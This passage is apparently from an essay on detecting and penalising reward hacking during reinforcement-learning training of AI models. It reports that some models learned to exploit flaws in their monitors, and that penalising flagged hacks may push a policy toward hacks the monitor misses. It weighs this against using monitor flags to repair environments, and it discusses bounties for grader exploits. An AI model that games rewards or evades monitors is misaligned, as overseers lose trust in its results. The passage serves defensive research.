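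Continuous review best suits a policy that keeps changing, but how well it works depends on what developers do when it flags a hack. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. Its grading system gave each confirmed hack zero reward. This removes the immediate incentive to use those hacks but, as Redwood Research warned, may push the policy towards hacks the monitor misses. Such a shift would not show up in the 2% figure, which counts only confirmed hacks.

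*Steering RL Training* found evidence for both effects. Penalising flagged attempts reduced reward hacking more than screening them out, but some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitors. Penalties based on inaccurate monitors also did more damage to the models' programming ability. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes training a model against a detector from using the detector only to check the result. Either can select for hidden misbehaviour, but training against the detector is likely to do so sooner. It is safer to use most of the monitors' flags to find and repair flawed environments, and to keep some monitors out of the reward. Anthropic says it modified its newest training monitor to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

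Bounties could bring in people who think differently from the usual reviewers. The developer could easily check a claimed exploit by running the submitted answer and seeing whether it scores highly without doing the task. But outsiders would need access to the grading code, or at least permission to submit many answers to it, which developers have commercial reasons to refuse. A bounty for employees and contractors would avoid that problem, but fewer people would take part, and they would probably share more of the usual reviewers' blind spots.
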